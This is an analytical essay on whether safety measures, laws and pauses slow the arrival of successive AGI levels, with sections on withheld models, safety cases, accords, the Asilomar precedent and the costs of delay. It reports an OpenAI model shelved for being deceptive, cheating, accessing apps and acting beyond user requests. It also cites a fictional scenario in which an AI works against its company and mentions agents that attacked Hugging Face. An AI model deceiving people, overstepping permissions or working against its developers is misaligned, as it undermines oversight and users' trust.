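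The cancelled release has had more attention than the pauses, but it is weaker evidence of slower progress. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September and planned to follow it with GPT-6.1 Astra in October. The new model was expected to be much better at working without human help (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). On 28 September the company confirmed that it would not release the model. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model was too deceptive and did more than users had asked without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). It had also become more persistent at completing tasks (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). GPT-6.2 Astra came out in mid-November.

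GPT-6.1 Astra already existed, so shelving it didn't directly delay any level. Teaching its successor to check back may even be progress on the DeepMind scale, which counts knowing when to ask for help as part of generality. A model that keeps going when it should ask is therefore less capable as well as less safe.

The two leading companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, have stronger models that they haven't released. More than two dozen people told Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, about the internal debates over them. Many employees no longer believe the companies can release these models safely. Some want to keep future models inside the companies, and others want to stop training new ones. Worried people may be more willing to talk to a reporter, so these sources may not represent the whole staff. But Anthropic itself told Mills that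 it had delayed pretraining of a recent model to allow for more security, which postponed building the model and not just releasing it.

Withheld models also make it harder to date the levels, because outsiders may mistake the release date for the date a level was reached.

Company thresholds have so far had little visible effect on timing. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November and announced the next day that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. There is no sign that it delayed anything as a result.

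OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to document safety before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this documentation would be a "safety case", a structured argument from evidence like those used in aviation and nuclear power. 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* describes how the review works. Someone from another team looks for flaws in the safety case and writes a report, and any of several senior leaders, including the chief scientist, can veto the run. Training stops automatically if nobody responds to a priority alert in time.

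This is close to what the ethical argument predicts, because the company has to produce proof before improving the model further. OpenAI was still putting the rules into practice in late September, and it can change them. Constantin reports that it had already begun rewriting its risk thresholds in August, after an Astra model came near a critical threshold for hacking ability.

Many other safety measures apply only once a model exists. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* lists sandboxing during research; alignment tests and monitoring before and during internal use; and protection against misuse when the public gets access. Of these, only sandboxing can directly delay the development of a level of AGI.

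No delay of known length is long enough to turn a series of shortening waits into lengthening ones. Suppose faster research would otherwise reduce three successive waits to 24, 12 and 6 months. For each wait to be longer than the one before, safety measures would have to add more than 12 months to the second and more than 18 to the third.

### Laws, accords and proposals

The laws that already bind AI companies mostly require them to assess risks and disclose information. A California law that took effect in January 2026 requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general models to assess and reduce serious risks. Neither law requires a company to get a licence before training a model.

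The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026, is voluntary. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. Auditors might find problems that lead a company to pause, but neither deadline limits how fast it can improve its models.

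Congress is considering a major AI safety bill, and Anthropic has circulated its own draft, which has no legal force. Under Anthropic's draft, the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the bill in Congress. Anthropic has promised to rewrite a provision that would override some state laws.

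The United States and China have agreed on principles for AI but not on limits. Condon reports that in September Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed to share information on AI dangers. Trump then told reporters that the US would not be "putting on brakes". In *The AI arms race has a new front*, Thorbecke (2026) writes that after the two met again in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details.

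The boldest proposal is a ban on developing superintelligence. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from technology, published its *Statement on Superintelligence*, which calls for a ban until there is broad scientific agreement that superintelligence can be developed safely, and strong public support. The statement defines superintelligence as AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks, so a ban would apply mainly to Level 5 and need not delay the first four levels. An enforced ban could make the wait for Level 5 much longer than the wait for any earlier level, but the statement is a petition with no legal force.

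AI company leaders have proposed slowing down earlier. In Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive sets out three steps:

1. Companies give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, so that they can check safety promises.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

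Anthropic has committed only to the first step. The second needs government help because some forms of coordination are legally difficult. Amodei does not propose to halt training altogether. His essay came out on 12 September, and leaders of other large AI companies also called for a slowdown, as Gibson (2026) reports in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*.

OpenAI's later proposal, *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), comes closest to the ethical argument. It describes a series of limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. At each limit, developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before going further. OpenAI would judge when a model reaches a limit partly by its perplexity, a measure of how well it predicts text. But the company hasn't set the limits or explained how a developer would pass the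 first check, so nobody can calculate how long each check would delay development.

The AI Futures Project describes a slowdown in an alternative ending to *AI 2027*. The leading company finds signs that its best AI is working against it, brings in outside researchers and goes back to models whose reasoning people can read. Superintelligence still arrives in 2028, only months later than in the ending without a slowdown. The project doesn't present this ending as a recommendation. Because the ending is fiction, it isn't evidence of how long a real slowdown would last.

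### Pressure not to wait

A company that pauses alone may lose its lead. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Downes, 2026), a commentary on Amodei's essay, quotes Anthropic's argument that a pause by one laboratory "would change who the front-runner is" without creating the wider debate that is missing. OpenAI also says that its pauses weakened its competitive position.

Models that anyone can download limit how long the leading companies could wait together. On 3 December 2026 the best downloadable model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was about three months behind the best public closed models (Raschka, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, 2026). *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Epoch AI, 2026) gives a longer lag for hacking ability. If the leading American companies stopped for a year and Moonshot kept up its pace, Moonshot would overtake their present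 public models in about three months. Moonshot might slow down too if it relies on copying the leaders' methods, but the leaders can't count on that.

The rewards for being first also rise with each level. Morris and colleagues warn that the first nation to reach ASI might gain a large military advantage. Governments therefore have more reason to hurry as capability increases, even though people also have more reason to wait. Unless a government can verify that its rivals have also stopped, it may fear being overtaken more than it fears its own system.

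### The Asilomar precedent

Biologists once stopped part of their own research because they thought it might be dangerous. In July 1974 Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists worldwide to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. They feared that bacteria carrying genes from tumour viruses or genes for antibiotic resistance might escape and spread.

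In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most recombinant DNA research after a general pause of about seven months. They also agreed to use stricter containment for riskier experiments and to keep postponing the most dangerous ones. The US National Institutes of Health turned the agreement into detailed guidelines in June 1976, and began to relax them within three years as evidence of safety accumulated. By 1978 scientists had made human insulin in bacteria, and it went on sale in the early 1980s.

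Berg (2008) wrote in *Asilomar 1975* that, as far as anyone knew, none of the countless experiments since then had harmed public health. That could mean that the precautions worked or that the original fears were exaggerated.

Asilomar shows that scientists can agree to wait and keep to the agreement, but it doesn't suggest that each wait must be longer than the last. The strictest limits came first, when biologists knew least about the danger, and later experiments needed less proof of safety. If AI followed the same pattern, safety concerns would add the most delay at the level where people first took the danger seriously.

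AI may follow a different pattern from recombinant DNA. Recombinant DNA looked safer as biologists gained experience with it, while more capable AI has so far shown new kinds of misbehaviour. A pause on AI would also be harder to enforce. Most of the biologists depended on public grants, which the NIH could refuse to anyone who broke its guidelines, whereas AI companies fund research with revenue and private investment.

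### The value and cost of extra time

Those who want longer intervals think extra time would now be useful. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to deceive people or carry out cyberattacks, but that researchers can learn a great deal about those dangers from today's models. He believes even an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capability levels could greatly reduce the risk of disaster, if developers spent the time on alignment. He fears that within six to 12 months of his essay, a group of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the entire internet. Pachocki thinks no laboratory can responsibly keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer, and he hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common.

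Both men also see drawbacks to waiting. Amodei expects AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Pachocki's strongest argument for continuing quickly is that people will need powerful, well-behaved AI to protect computer systems from hostile AI and to counter new dangers such as engineered pathogens. If the careful developers alone slowed down, their defensive systems might come too late.

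Whether delaying advanced AI would save lives overall depends on how much the delay would reduce the risk of human extinction. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI could prevent a tenth of those deaths, a one-year delay would result in about 6 million more deaths. By this rough calculation, which counts only the roughly 8.2 billion people alive today, the delay would save more lives than were lost if it reduced the chance of extinction by more than about 0.07 percentage points. Many people who fear extreme risks would expect a larger reduction from a year of serious safety work. Someone who thinks that less careful developers would use the year to catch up could expect no reduction, or an increase.
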